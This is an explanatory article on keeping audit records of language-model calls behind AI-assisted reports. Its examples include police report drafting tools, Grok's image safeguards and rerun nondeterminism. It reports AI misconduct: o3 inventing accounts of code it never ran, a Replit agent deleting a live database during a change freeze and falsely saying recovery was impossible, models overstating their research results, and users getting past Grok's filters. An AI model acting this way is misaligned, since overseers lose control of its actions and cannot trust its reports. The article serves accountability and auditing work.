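# Audit records for AI-assisted reports: checking afterwards what the model did

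## What happens to a model's output before it reaches a report?

An AI-assisted report is a document that a language model helped to write and that a person or an organisation issues as its own. A program gives the model some material, and the model returns text or a selection. Code and people then keep, change or discard parts of that output, and the finished report contains only what remains. An audit record stores the details of one such exchange, including the material the model received, everything it returned and what happened to each part of the output. It lets someone who was not there check afterwards how the model behaved.

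AI helps draft reports in several fields. Some police officers use software that drafts incident reports from body-camera audio. Clinicians use "ambient scribes", which listen to a consultation and draft the note or letter. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* holds the clinician responsible for whatever enters the patient's record. An incident-response team at Cisco has experimented with AI-drafted write-ups of exercises in which staff talk through a fictitious cyberattack. *From Forecasts to Auditable Reports* (Kim and Hwang, 2026) describes a system that drafts monthly risk reports on South Korean housing guarantees. The Australian Bureau of Statistics says in its *AI transparency statement* (2026) that it uses generative AI to help develop and review written content. The use of AI in official statistics is still at an early stage. In *State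 of the Statistical System 2026* (2026), the UK's Office for Statistics Regulation found that it was used mostly for research, testing and administrative support, and little in routine production.

### The model, the prompt and the validator

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of a word) from the text so far, using numerical weights set during training. The prompt is the instructions and material that the software sends the model in one call. Because the predictions are probabilities, the same prompt can yield different text on different runs, and Cisco attributes most of the inconsistencies its team encountered to this. For example, one run might recommend resetting every password in the company, while another might recommend resetting only a few.

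A model can give the same wrong answer every time it is run. In *When Stability Fails*, Riasat (2026) gave three models a table of gene statistics, with the setting that controls randomness at zero, and ran each prompt ten times. On one ranking task, each model returned the same list all ten times. One model's list matched the reference list from standard statistical software, another's overlapped with it slightly, and the third's did not overlap with it at all.

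Software usually requests the response in a machine-readable format such as JSON, a notation of named fields, so that ordinary code can read it. A response can be valid JSON and still be incomplete. *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (Microsoft, 2026) describes a prototype that turned industrial shift logs into summaries. On synthetic logs, every output was valid JSON, but in each one the model had silently left at least one required section missing or empty.

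A validator is ordinary code that compares each element of the model's response with fixed rules or with the source, then accepts, modifies or drops that element. *Bridging Probabilistic LLMs and Deterministic Statistical Validation* (Lu, Zheng and Han, 2026) describes validators built for the tables in clinical-trial reports. When a cell gives a count and a percentage, one of these validators recomputes the percentage from the count and the denominator and compares the result with the percentage in the cell. The check involves no prediction, so the same input always gets the same result.

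The code also has to recognize the labels in the tables it checks. It found every error that Lu and colleagues had planted when the tables used the labels it expected. When they reworded the labels but kept the same kinds of error, the version that needed exact matches found about 53% of the errors. Adding a language model to interpret the labels raised that to 99%, with the code still doing all the arithmetic.

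### Forty findings in, ten findings out

In an invented but ordinary case, a vulnerability scanner, a program that probes an organisation's computers for known weaknesses, has produced 40 findings, F01 to F40, each with a severity. The security team wants a short report for management. The team's software puts all 40 findings into a prompt and instructs the model to choose the most important ones and rank them, giving the identifier and severity of each. Each of the 40 findings is a *provided item*, meaning a piece of material with its own identifier that the software gives the model in a call.

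The model responds with a list of 12 lines. Each line is a *returned entry*, one element of the raw response before the software checks it. Once code has tidied the list, the original lines are gone unless the software saved them first.

The validator checks the entries in order. Nine have a real identifier and the severity the scanner assigned, so they pass unchanged. The entry for F12 gives the severity as "critical", but the scanner rated it "medium". The validator restores the scanner's value and keeps the entry, which is now a *modified output*, a returned entry that a check or a person altered before it reached the report. Another entry names F47, which doesn't exist, and the last repeats F03, which appears earlier in the list. The validator removes both. Each is a *dropped output*, a returned entry that a check or a person removed before the report went to its readers. For each intervention,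 the validator stores a *reason code*, a fixed label such as "unknown identifier" or "duplicate", so that anyone can later count interventions by cause without interpreting free text.

Ten entries are left. A *selected entry* is a returned entry that reaches the report, unchanged or modified, so F12 is both selected and modified. The other 30 findings are *omitted items*, which the model was given but never returned.

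Entries are what the model produced, and items are what it received, so they are counted separately. Of the 12 entries, the validator left nine unchanged, modified one and dropped two. Of the 40 items, the model returned ten and omitted 30. The two dropped entries don't add to the 30 omitted items, because F47 was never an item and F03 is in the report. The validator therefore kept no genuine finding out of this report. Any missing findings are ones the model didn't select, and the validator has no rule against that because the model's task was to choose among them.

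The faults in the example all have real counterparts. In Riasat's experiment, Claude Opus 4.5 returned 20 gene identifiers per run that were not in the table, while GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 returned none. The experiment used one dataset and three models that have since been replaced by newer ones, so it illustrates the fault but doesn't establish a general rate. *Rich-Media Re-Ranker* (2026), which describes a system for reordering search results, lists duplicate, invalid and missing identifiers as faults that make a ranked list unusable. Missing identifiers are faults in that system because its model has to return every candidate, whereas the scanner prompt tells the model to choose among candidates, so omissions are expected.

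Models seem to return invalid responses more often when they are given longer lists. In *VLM-as-a-Judge for Person Re-Identification*, Dominguez-Dager, Cazorla and Lepetit (2026) had a model rank numbered photographs of people and used code to reject any response that was not a complete reordering. The first response failed about 1% of the time or less with six or ten photographs, and roughly 5% to 35% of the time with 40, depending on the test. The software then prompted the model again, up to twice, and discarded whatever was still invalid, at most 2.6%. Picking a dozen lines of text out of 40 is probably easier than reordering 40 photographs, so these percentages won't carry over to the scanner. Each retry is a separate call with its own raw response, but the final ranking doesn't show that it took place.

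Microsoft's rebuilt pipeline handles conflicts like the one over F12 by using the severity in the source record. Each answer from the model includes that record's identifier. The code copies the severity from the record, whatever the model returned, and logs both values if they differ. This corrects the label but not the ranking. The model may have ranked F12 third because it had classified it as critical, and the validator leaves it in third place because the scanner's data contain no correct ranking to compare with.

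### The person who signs

The ten entries now go to an analyst, who reads them, writes an introduction and signs. The analyst could also delete or change entries, which would then count as dropped or modified outputs, just like those the validator drops or modifies. In this example, the analyst keeps all ten unchanged.

Some pipelines leave every decision about the model's output to a person. In Kim and Hwang's pipeline, code establishes the forecast, the recent baseline, the direction of change and the comparable past periods before the model drafts anything. Eight kinds of check then flag claims that depart from these facts, and the analyst decides whether to accept, revise or reject what the model wrote.

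Model-written prose needs human review more than a ranked list does. Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Grounded LLM-Assisted Android Mobile Forensic Reporting*, had three models write reports on the contents of two phones and broke the six reports into 612 separate claims. Although the models worked from evidence that people had already reviewed, 163 of the claims had no support in it. For one phone, as a deliberate stress test, the rules allowed no reportable facts, but the models still produced 65 claims. A validator can catch a citation to a record that does not exist, but it will mostly miss a sentence that overstates what a real record shows. Das and colleagues therefore leave the investigator with authority over the final report. NHS England likewise tells clinicians to check the AI scribe's notes every time, and Cisco holds that authors must understand and take responsibility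 for every word.

But an analyst who signs a report can only vouch for what they saw. If the screen shows ten clean findings, the analyst can't tell that the model invented finding F47 or inflated F12. The analyst also won't notice the 30 findings that the model didn't return, one of which may have belonged in the report.

### A debugging log is not an audit record

Those facts belong in the *audit record*, the stored account of one model call, from the items provided to the final outcome. The records in sequence form the *audit trail*. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) uses "audit trail" more broadly, for a ledger that covers a model from its training data through its approval and deployment to its daily operation. The records of single calls would be the last part of such a ledger.

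An *audit trail* has to meet a higher standard than the logs that nearly all software writes, though many organisations will feel that those logs are enough. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines a log as a record of the events in an organisation's systems and networks. It defines an audit trail as a chronological record sufficient for someone to reconstruct and examine the sequence of events from start to result.

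A case from US elections shows what falls between the two definitions. Officials tried to read the audit trail of an electronic voting machine and found it close to useless. *Audit Trails in Voting Machines*, from the Cooperative Computing Lab, reports that the messages did not distinguish deck zero of one ballot from deck zero of another, that some of the data were wrong, and that uncommon but expected events appeared under alarming labels such as "Exception!". The lab guesses that managers told the programmers to supply a log, and that the programmers added a few lines to the debugging files they already had. Nobody seems to have tried to read the result before the election.

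According to the lab, a debugging file has an improvised format, skips normal events and records only part of the system's state. An audit trail needs a fixed format and must record every essential event, normal or not, and all of the essential state. Apache, whose Log4j library handles logging for many Java programs, says that diagnostic messages have levels, from "debug" up to "error", but that levels are meaningless for audit events because the software always records those events.

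For the scanner call, the debugging log might contain only a one-line warning that an unknown identifier, F47, was skipped. That is all a programmer needs to fix a bug, but it leaves out the nine entries that passed, the severity the model first gave F12, and the 30 omissions, none of which caused an error. A saved transcript of the exchange with the model includes the twelve entries but doesn't show what happened to them afterwards. *Paper Pilot* (2026) describes a system for drafting scientific manuscripts. The system's audit log records why people accepted, revised or rejected particular claims, and the paper treats it as "evidence of process control", not merely a record of conversation.

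The people who read an audit record are usually not the programmers who wrote the code. The operator, the organisation that runs the pipeline, reads it to see whether its prompts and checks work. An outside auditor reads it to test the operator's claims, a regulator to see whether the operator kept to the rules, and a court to settle who did what. An incident team reads it after something has gone wrong. Ojewale and colleagues describe a hypothetical hospital where follow-up on abnormal test results has become less reliable, often after visits whose notes an AI assistant drafted. The safety team needs to know which version of the assistant was running and how often clinicians accepted its suggestions with almost no edits.

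Most of these readers have no particular reason to trust the operator's account, so the record needs some properties that a debugging file doesn't. It should be *tamper-evident*, meaning that later alterations can be detected, though not necessarily prevented. If someone at the company deletes the line about F47 next year, the deletion should be detectable. The record should also satisfy a *completeness invariant*, which requires every logged request to have exactly one logged outcome. A record that contains the scanner request with no result, or with two results, breaks this rule.

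To test the validator itself, an auditor can feed it a *seeded fault*, a deliberately bad entry, and see whether the validator catches it. For example, the auditor could add an F99 to the model's list. Lu and colleagues ran the same kind of test on a larger scale, planting 15 errors in each of ten simulated trial packages, and found that rewording a label could make the code miss errors.

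## Why is an unrecorded claim about a model's behaviour weak?

Keeping an audit record costs money and creates documents that an opposing lawyer can demand. An organisation may therefore prefer a cheaper way to answer questions about its model. It can point to the person who signed the report or to the provider's assurance that the safeguards work. It can also ask the model what it did, or send the same prompt again. In cases from 2025 and 2026, each of these did little to settle doubts raised by people outside the organisation.

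### The word of the person who signed

Axon, a US maker of police equipment, sells Draft One, which turns the audio from an officer's body camera into a draft police report. The officer edits the draft, signs a statement that the report is accurate and, in many departments, pastes the text into a separate records system. In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, reported from the product's manuals and from police emails and settings that Draft One saved neither the first draft nor any later version. Once the officer closed the window, the only way to tell which sentences the software had written was to rely on the officer's memory. An Axon product manager had told a roundtable that the company designed it this way because it didn't want to create "more disclosure headaches" for its customers.

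Draft One had audit logs, but they showed little more than that an officer had requested a draft and signed the statement. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they couldn't list the reports Draft One had helped write. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, could find more than 3,000, but only because its reports carried a disclosure that staff could search for.

Axon had access to more data than its customers did. When a Colorado department struggled to answer a request for its Draft One reports, Axon exported the data from its own internal tracking. Axon's *Edit Analysis for Draft One* (2025) also describes a programme in which a language model compares drafts with the reports officers submitted and summarises the edits. The comparison a defence lawyer would want was therefore technically possible, at least for the agencies that took part.

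The missing draft matters most when a report contains a mistake. *AI is writing police reports, but studies find it doesn't save time* (Fradella and White, 2026) describes a test that Australia's ABC News reported. Draft One wrote that a person with a hidden firearm had previously threatened a woman's life, although the woman had said on camera that there had been no threats. An officer caught the error because the department was testing the tool on an old case. If the sentence had reached a signed report, a reader with only the final text couldn't have known whether the officer had lied, misremembered or overlooked the software's mistake.

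The officer's signature is supposed to rule out the last of these. But in Police1's *AI can write the police report. But who defends it in court?*, Eric Atstupenas, a lawyer for Massachusetts police chiefs, warns that officers may check the first few drafts closely and then read less carefully after dozens that look right. Some departments have Draft One plant obvious errors that the officer must delete before submitting. Axon's examples include a spy network of highly trained squirrels. Deleting a planted error shows that the officer looked at that sentence, but an invented threat is much easier to miss.

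### What California's law changed

California passed SB 524, a law on AI-written police reports, in October 2025. While the legislature was considering the bill, its supporters disagreed about whether Axon's Draft One could already comply. EFF said it couldn't, because it didn't keep drafts. The California Public Defenders Association, quoted in a legislative analysis, Zur's *SB 524* (2025), said the software could supply everything the bill required after a change to its settings. The association seems to have been right about the audit trail but wrong about the drafts. Just after the governor signed the bill, the Fresno police told KVPR (*New state law requires additional safeguards when police use generative AI*) that Draft One already produced the required trail, but they were still working with Axon on a way to store the first draft.

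The enacted text, archived as AGORA's *California SB 524*, requires an agency to keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the official report. The agency must also keep an audit trail that identifies who used the AI and what footage, if any, was used to create the report. An earlier version, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 524* (2025), would also have required the trail to identify anyone who changed the report. The final law omits that requirement, so a reader can compare the first draft with the signed report but may not learn who made each change.

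Axon has since changed the product. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes a setting, planned for December 2025, that retains original drafts for US agencies. It is off by default so that agencies can update their retention policies before the software starts storing drafts. When it is on, Axon stores the draft as it stood before the officer began editing, but none of the edited versions.

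Even the stored draft doesn't fully show who wrote what. Before Draft One generates the narrative, the officer can type or dictate further details for it to include. Axon doesn't store those details and logs only that the officer supplied some. SB 524 defines a first draft as one "produced solely by artificial intelligence", but a sentence in the stored draft may come from the audio or the officer's unsaved details, or the model may have made it up. If the audio doesn't support the sentence, nobody can tell afterwards whether the officer or the model introduced it.

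Police forces took different approaches to writing reports with AI in 2026. San Diego Police Department's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), an order of 31 December, authorised no generative AI for writing reports. By July, however, the department was asking vendors for information about such tools, according to Los Angeles Times' *San Diego looks at using AI to help officers write police reports* (2026). Los Angeles signed a $235 million deal with Axon that includes a drafting tool, with officers' review as a safeguard. Phoenix began a 90-day trial of Draft One in October. Prosecutors in Connecticut imposed a moratorium on AI-drafted reports, and those in King County, Washington, had refused them since 2024.

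In November 2026 Daniel Fenzel, a court commissioner in Maricopa County, Arizona, considered the arrest of a driver whom a state trooper accused of driving drunk at over 100 miles per hour. The trooper's statement disclosed help from Truleo, another AI drafting tool, and said that every fact came from the trooper's own account, but that account wasn't attached. According to ABC15's *Court releases DUI suspect after AI-generated police report*, Fenzel couldn't determine whether the trooper or the AI had written the allegations, found that he couldn't establish probable cause, and released the driver. The prosecution could still go ahead, and the court scheduled an arraignment.

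A second case that month involved Draft One itself. ABC15's *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* describes an arrest in the town of Gilbert after a domestic disturbance. Fenzel found probable cause for the misdemeanour charges but gave the evidence limited weight, because the court had little information about how much the AI had contributed. He rejected the felony charge for reasons unrelated to AI. Gilbert's police say they know of no other commissioner in the county who has raised the issue, so this is one judicial officer's view and not settled law.

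The county's prosecutors had meanwhile drafted a disclaimer in which officers state that AI helped only with grammar, organisation, formatting and clarity, and that they supplied every fact themselves. This is another claim that a court can't check without the draft. It is also a poor description of how Draft One works, since the tool takes many of its facts from the recording.

### The provider's word

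In early 2026, users of the social network X used Grok, the chatbot built by Elon Musk's company xAI, to turn photographs of women and children into sexualised images. On 14 January, X's safety team said that technical measures now prevented the Grok account from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, for any user (The Washington Times, 2026).

Journalists soon obtained such images anyway. Diciu's *Elon Musk's X still allows users to share sexual images* describes how *Guardian* reporters uploaded photographs of fully clothed women to Grok's standalone app and received short videos of them undressing. X's statement may still have been accurate, because it covered Grok's account on X and left out what the standalone app would allow. But a reader who took it to mean that Grok no longer undressed people would have been wrong.

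Reuters ran a more systematic test, which NDTV's *Grok Creates Sexualised Images Even When Told Subjects Don't Consent* covered in detail. Nine reporters submitted clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked Grok for sexualised versions, often adding that the subject hadn't consented. Grok complied in 45 of 55 cases (82%) in mid-January and 29 of 43 (67%) near the end of the month. Reuters couldn't tell whether the drop was due to a change to the model, a change of policy or chance. If the two batches were comparable, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. X and xAI didn't answer questions about what they had changed in between.

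Outside testing of this kind can refute a claim more easily than confirm it. A single image disproves the claim that nobody can make such images, but 43 refusals would have shown only that Grok refused those 43 requests. To judge whether a safeguard works in general use, an outsider would need to know how many requests users made, how many the system blocked and which version of the filter was running. xAI can record this information, and after the incident engineers proposed that image generators keep a verifiable record of their refusals.

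The doubts remained in June. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that *Wired* found dozens of non-consensual sexual images on Grok's website, and that guides to evading the restrictions were circulating openly. An image still online proves that a safeguard failed at some point, but not necessarily after the January changes.

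### The model's account of its own work

One of the first admissions in the Grok affair was a post by the chatbot itself. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) quotes the post, in which Grok wrote "We've identified lapses in safeguards" and promised an urgent fix. The post reads like a company statement, but a language model writes by predicting likely text, so it can produce such a sentence whether or not an engineer has identified anything.

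In *Investigating Truthfulness in a Pre-Release o3 Model* (2025), the research lab Transluce tested an early version of OpenAI's o3 without giving it any tool for running code. In many conversations, o3 still described code it had supposedly run. When a user asked for a large random prime number, o3 gave a number that wasn't prime and described the Python program and tests it had supposedly used to find it. When the user pointed out the error, o3 attributed it to a copying mistake and added that the real prime was lost. In other conversations, it described using a laptop outside the chat.

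Transluce suggested several causes, one of which bears directly on auditing. Models like o3 reason in a hidden passage before they answer, and the software discards that passage before the user's next message. When the user then asks how the model reached its answer, the model no longer has that reasoning, so it writes a plausible explanation from what remains of the conversation. The same would happen if the security team in the scanner example asked its model why it had listed the non-existent finding F47. The explanation would be a new output that somebody would also have to check.

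A model's false account of what it did can do practical damage. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an AI agent from the company Replit. An agent is a model that can act through software, for instance by running commands. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on changes, but the agent deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent wrote that it had deleted the database and that a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier state, couldn't recover the data. Lemkin tried a rollback anyway and it worked. He also complained that the agent had earlier covered up bugs with invented data and false test results.

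Nothing in the wording showed that the admission was true and the statement about recovery was false. Lemkin found out by looking at the database and trying the rollback. An incident team can likewise use a model's account as a lead to follow up.

Newer models still produce unreliable accounts of their work. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI describes asking two of them to invent an AI training method as good as a recent human-designed one they hadn't seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated what they had achieved. A reader with only the write-ups would have overestimated the work, but Epoch could compare them with the measured results.

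### Running the model again

If nobody saved the original response, the obvious remedy is to send the same prompt again. A setting called temperature controls the model's randomness. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so in theory the same prompt should always produce the same text.

In practice it often doesn't, because computers round numbers. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives zero on an ordinary computer, since the 0.1 disappears in the rounding. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. The order of operations therefore affects the result, and a language model performs billions of operations for each token.

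A provider's servers process many customers' requests together in batches. The batch size depends on how busy the service is, and it can change the order in which the chips add up the numbers for each request. This can alter the results slightly. When two candidate tokens are almost equally probable, a slight difference can swap their ranking, and everything the model writes afterwards depends on the token it picked.

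Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, measured the effect in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). It asked one of Alibaba's Qwen models about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight gave it as New York City.

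Here the first difference was harmless because Queens is part of New York City. In a ranked list of security findings, a near-tie could decide which finding comes last and which is left out. Repeatability also varies with the task and the system. The three models in Riasat's gene-ranking test each returned the same list ten times in a row.

Thinking Machines also fixed the problem by rewriting the relevant calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, and all 1,000 answers came out the same. The fix made the model slower. In a test on a smaller model, 1,000 responses took 42 seconds instead of 26. An operator that runs its own model this way can replay a call exactly if it has kept the model's weights, the software version, the settings and the complete prompt, which together make up most of an audit record.

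Without exact replay, reruns can only estimate how often a fault occurs. Suppose the scanner team's model invents an identifier in 5% of runs. Twenty reruns would then all miss the fault about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). If F47 did appear again, that would show that the model can produce it, but not that it did so on the day in question. EFF noticed the same gap in Draft One. When an officer generated several drafts from one recording, nobody could compare them afterwards to see whether the AI had interpreted the audio differently.

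Most organisations rent their models from a provider, and these models change. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave GPT-4 the same questions in March and June 2023. Its accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%. Providers also offer dated versions that are meant to stay fixed, but later withdraw them. OpenAI removed GPT-4.5 from its programming interface in July 2025, less than five months after releasing it. A dispute over a police report can easily last longer than five months.

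### From verifiable claims to audits

In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin, Wang and colleagues (2020) asked how AI developers could make claims about their systems that other people could check. They called a claim verifiable if it is falsifiable and people can use evidence and arguments to judge how likely it is to be true. "Our safeguards work" hardly meets that definition, but "Our filter blocked 98% of the requests of this type in March" does if someone outside the company can examine the requests.

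Brundage and colleagues proposed ten ways to produce such evidence, including outside audits, rewards for people who find bias, secure hardware and audit trails. They observed that AI systems lacked traceable logs of how people had designed, built and operated them, and recommended that standards bodies develop audit trail requirements for safety-critical uses. In 2020 these proposals were mostly plans for future work, and they left open who would do the checking and how much the checkers would be allowed to see.

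The 2026 proposals focus on those questions. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage and a new group of colleagues argue that independent auditors need secure access to AI companies' non-public information. They grade audits by how much assurance each can give, from a level similar to the limited outside testing that companies already permit to one that would be strong enough to support an international treaty. California has begun to write standards for auditors into law. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that the governor's office calls them the nation's first standards for independent third-party audits of AI.

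An auditor with full access can still check only what the company kept. Even if Axon had opened its offices to auditors in early 2025, they could not have reconstructed a first draft that disappeared when the officer closed the browser window. To address this part of the problem, Ojewale and colleagues propose a ledger in which organisations would record events as they happen.

### How far trust and liability go

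A sceptic could reply that people rely on unrecorded claims all the time. An Axon executive defended Draft One by arguing that nobody made officers save every draft when they began using word processors. Courts accept an officer's testimony because the officer gives it under oath, can be cross-examined and has a career to lose. Companies also have money and reputations at stake.

Reputational and legal risks probably make the average claim more honest and the average safeguard better. Atstupenas points out that an officer whose credibility suffers may become unable to testify, which is a strong reason to read a draft properly. Public anger clearly moved X to restrict Grok. Clubic reports that SpaceX, by then xAI's owner, put the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million when it prepared to go public.

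The comparison with word processors is weaker. EFF answers that a typed report has one author, whereas a Draft One report combines the work of the officer and Axon. Cross-examination can test what an officer remembers seeing, but it works much less well on a sentence the officer didn't write and may not remember approving.

Liability also depends on evidence about who did what. Without the software's draft, an officer can blame the software for a false sentence, and the vendor can blame the officer for failing to correct it. The threat of liability can also discourage record-keeping, since a company that keeps no drafts has none to hand over. Axon's product manager gave roughly this reason for not storing drafts.

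Police unions have a fair objection. The Peace Officers Research Association of California complained that SB 524 would add labour, training and storage costs, and that defence lawyers would use the disclosures to attack honest reports. According to Zur's analysis, these costs may be minor for each of about 600 agencies but significant statewide, possibly more than $150,000 in total. Defence lawyers may well use the disclosures this way, but the Arizona rulings suggest that a disclosure without a saved draft leaves the officer more exposed, because the court then knows that AI was involved and can't find out how much.

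A signature's value therefore depends on who will rely on the document and what else they can check. A signature is probably enough for a meeting summary, because the people who were there will notice a serious mistake. The driver in the Phoenix case also knew what had happened on the road, but he could not show the court which words in the report were the trooper's.

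## What should the record capture?

To find out who wrote the allegations in the Phoenix case, the court would have needed the trooper's own account, the software's draft and the trooper's changes to that draft. The scanner team needs a longer record because code also changes its model's output. The fields are easiest to follow in the order the pipeline produces them.

### Which call, and which software?

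The record of each call should include a unique identifier for the call, the identifier of the report it contributed to, the user who started it and the time. An investigator can then list all the calls behind one report, or all the reports written with AI, which the police in Lafayette couldn't do. The software should assign the call identifier before it sends the prompt, because otherwise a call that gets no response may leave no record.

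Many systems already record the time and the user, but these details don't show what the software asked the model to do. In *Your AI-Generated Reports Have No Paper Trail*, Siwakoti (2026) describes working with data at a bank and trying to reconstruct how a language model had produced text for a report. The database's query history showed the time and the user, but not the prompt or the version of its template.

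The exact model version matters because providers change their models. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises the names of fields in software monitoring data, has separate fields for the model requested and the model that responded. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* gives "gpt-4" as a sample value for the first and "gpt-4-0613" for the second. With only the short name, an auditor couldn't tell the March 2023 version of GPT-4 from the June version, which was much worse at recognising prime numbers. The provider's name is less reliable because an intermediary may pass the request to another company's model.

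The prompt version identifies the template, the fixed instructions into which the software inserts the findings. If someone changes "choose the most important findings" to "choose up to five findings", the model will omit more findings, and a reader who doesn't know about the change may blame the model. The record should also include the settings, especially the temperature and the maximum response length, which can cut a list short.

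The validator also needs a version number. If the team adds its rule against duplicates in March, the number of dropped outputs will rise that month even if the model behaves as before. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026), a draft internet standard for recording what AI agents do, includes a field for the software that makes the record. The version of that software matters because the software translates the agent's original data into the standard format, and a fault in the translation could look like a fault in the agent.

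### What the model received and returned

The list of provided items shows whether the model was given a particular finding. If F31 is missing from the report, the model may have passed over it, or the software may never have sent it. The software should build this list from the prompt it actually sends, because the last few findings may be cut from a prompt that is too long.

The record needs a content hash alongside each identifier, because the material behind an identifier can change. For example, the scanner might raise F12 from "medium" to "critical" a week later, which would make the validator's correction look like a mistake. A content hash is a short string that a standard function computes from a text, and in practice any change to the text produces a different string. If the stored copy of F12 no longer matches its hash, the reader knows that the model received different text. The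 team can recover the earlier wording only if it kept the earlier copy.

The record should also include the order of the items. If the model tends to choose findings near the top of the list, the team can detect this only by comparing the positions of many selected and omitted items. For pipelines that first search a collection of documents, OpenTelemetry recommends recording an identifier and a relevance score for each document returned.

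The system should store the raw response before any code parses it. *AURA* (2026) describes a system that diagnoses problems in recommendation software. When a response isn't valid JSON, its code uses pattern matching to extract what it can, and it logs parsing failures for engineers. A fallback like this could recover entries from the scanner team's call, but it might find only 11 of the 12. A log that starts after parsing would then contain those 11 entries and nothing to show that one was missing.

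Siwakoti would start with a hash of the model's output, arguing that people can often reconstruct the prompt and settings later but can't prove that the filed text matches what the model produced. This is good advice for text that goes into a report unchanged. In the scanner pipeline, the final list is supposed to differ from the raw response, so their hashes would differ every time, and the team needs both texts to see why.

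Retries, refusals and errors each need an entry too. These entries let a reader tell whether a section is missing because the model declined to write it, the connection failed or the model had nothing to report. OpenTelemetry has fields for the type of error and for the reason the model stopped, such as finishing normally or hitting the length limit. A retry should also link to the attempt it replaced, because otherwise a successful second attempt looks like a successful first one.

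Some checklists, such as the one in TechTarget's *What CISOs need to know about AI audit logs*, written for heads of corporate security, also include the model's reasoning, meaning how it reached its decision. Birkholz and colleagues provide an entry for reasoning text, which some providers supply only in encrypted form. The team can keep whatever the provider returns, but should treat it as another output of the model, because a model can easily describe work it never did, as Transluce's tests of o3 showed.

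### Several responses, one of them used

Some software requests several responses to the same prompt and uses the one that scores best on some test. The record has to include every response in full, because keeping only the chosen one can hide most of the model's mistakes.

Suppose each response has a 5% chance of containing an invented identifier, and the software draws three responses and chooses one without an invented identifier if it can. If the faults occur independently, the chosen response contains one only when all three do, which happens in 0.05³ of calls, or one in 8,000. A record of only the chosen responses would make the model look 400 times more reliable than it is. Faults in responses to the same prompt are probably not independent, so the true distortion would be smaller, but nobody could estimate it without the discarded responses.

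Selection can also distort the content. If nine out of ten responses include finding F31 and the software picks the tenth, a record of that response alone shows an ordinary omission by the model, even though the selection step removed the finding. A team that wanted F31 out of the report could even keep drawing responses until one left it out.

OpenTelemetry can represent this case, with a field for the number of candidate responses requested and a separate message for each candidate. The software records the messages only if the operator turns this on, so by default a reader might learn that there were three candidates but not what they contained. The team would also have to add a field for which candidate the software chose and by what rule.

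### What happened to each entry

Each returned entry gets a line of its own. For F47, it could look like this:

```json
{
  "call_id": "scan-0217",
  "entry": 8,
  "before": {"id": "F47", "severity": "high"},
  "after": null,
  "outcome": "dropped",
  "reason_code": "unknown_identifier",
  "decided_by": "validator 2.3"
}
```

The "before" field holds the model's output, and "after" is empty because nothing from this entry reached the report. A reader can check the decision by looking for F47 in the list of provided items. The line for F12 would have "critical" in "before", "medium" in "after", the outcome "modified" and a code such as "severity_mismatch". Without the earlier value, a reader would know that the validator had changed F12 but not whether the model had overstated or understated the severity.

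The last field separates the validator's decisions from the analyst's. If the validator corrects F12 and the analyst then deletes it, the record should list both events in order, with "dropped" as the final outcome. In some pipelines, other models make the decision. *Conflicted Records* (2026) describes one in which two models from different families argue about an output's quality, and models from three families then decide. The system stores every claim, vote and instruction as a structured record, so an operator can look up how each model voted without running a model again. Keeping raw verdicts like these beside the final decision also helps in judging the controls.

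The last things to capture are the final text and the human edits. The final text links the record to the document people read, and the edits show what the signer contributed. SB 524 doesn't require the names of the people who made the edits, but the scanner team should log a name and a time for each one.

Birkholz and colleagues go further for computer code and label each range of lines as human, AI, mixed or unknown. They have specified this part of the format but not yet tested it on real sessions. Police reports could use similar labels, though many Draft One sentences would have to be labeled "unknown" because Axon doesn't keep the details that officers add.

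### Do the numbers add up?

With these fields, anyone can run two simple checks on the scanner call. The first accounts for the entries the model returned:

12 returned = 9 unchanged + 1 modified + 2 dropped

The second accounts for the items the model received:

40 provided = 10 used + 30 omitted

An item counts as used if at least one selected entry refers to it, so F03 counts once even though it is repeated, and F47 does not count because it is invented.

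The second equation is too simple for the general case. Suppose the validator's rule had been to drop entries with a wrong severity instead of correcting them. The entries would still add up, with nine unchanged, none modified and three dropped. The items wouldn't, because nine used and 30 omitted make only 39. The missing one is F12. It isn't in the report, but the model did return it, so it isn't an omitted item either. The equation needs another term:

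provided = used + returned only in dropped entries + omitted

In this version of the example, that gives 40 = 9 + 1 + 30. The middle term is the amount of genuine material that the model chose but a check or a person later removed. If an important finding is missing from a report, this term helps show whether to investigate the model or the steps that followed.

The same equations work for prose if the software treats each sentence as an entry and records which items it relies on. A sentence may draw on several findings, and a finding that supports several sentences still counts only once. Additions by people need a separate line. If the analyst adds F31 by hand, the report has 11 findings, ten from the model's entries and one from the analyst.

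The two sides of an equation have to come from different sources, or the check can't fail. The team should count the 12 entries in the raw response and take the outcomes from the validator's log. If the parser lost an entry, the log would contain only 11 outcomes and the totals wouldn't match. If the software instead calculated the number of returned entries by adding up the outcomes, both sides would be 11 and the record would balance despite the lost entry.

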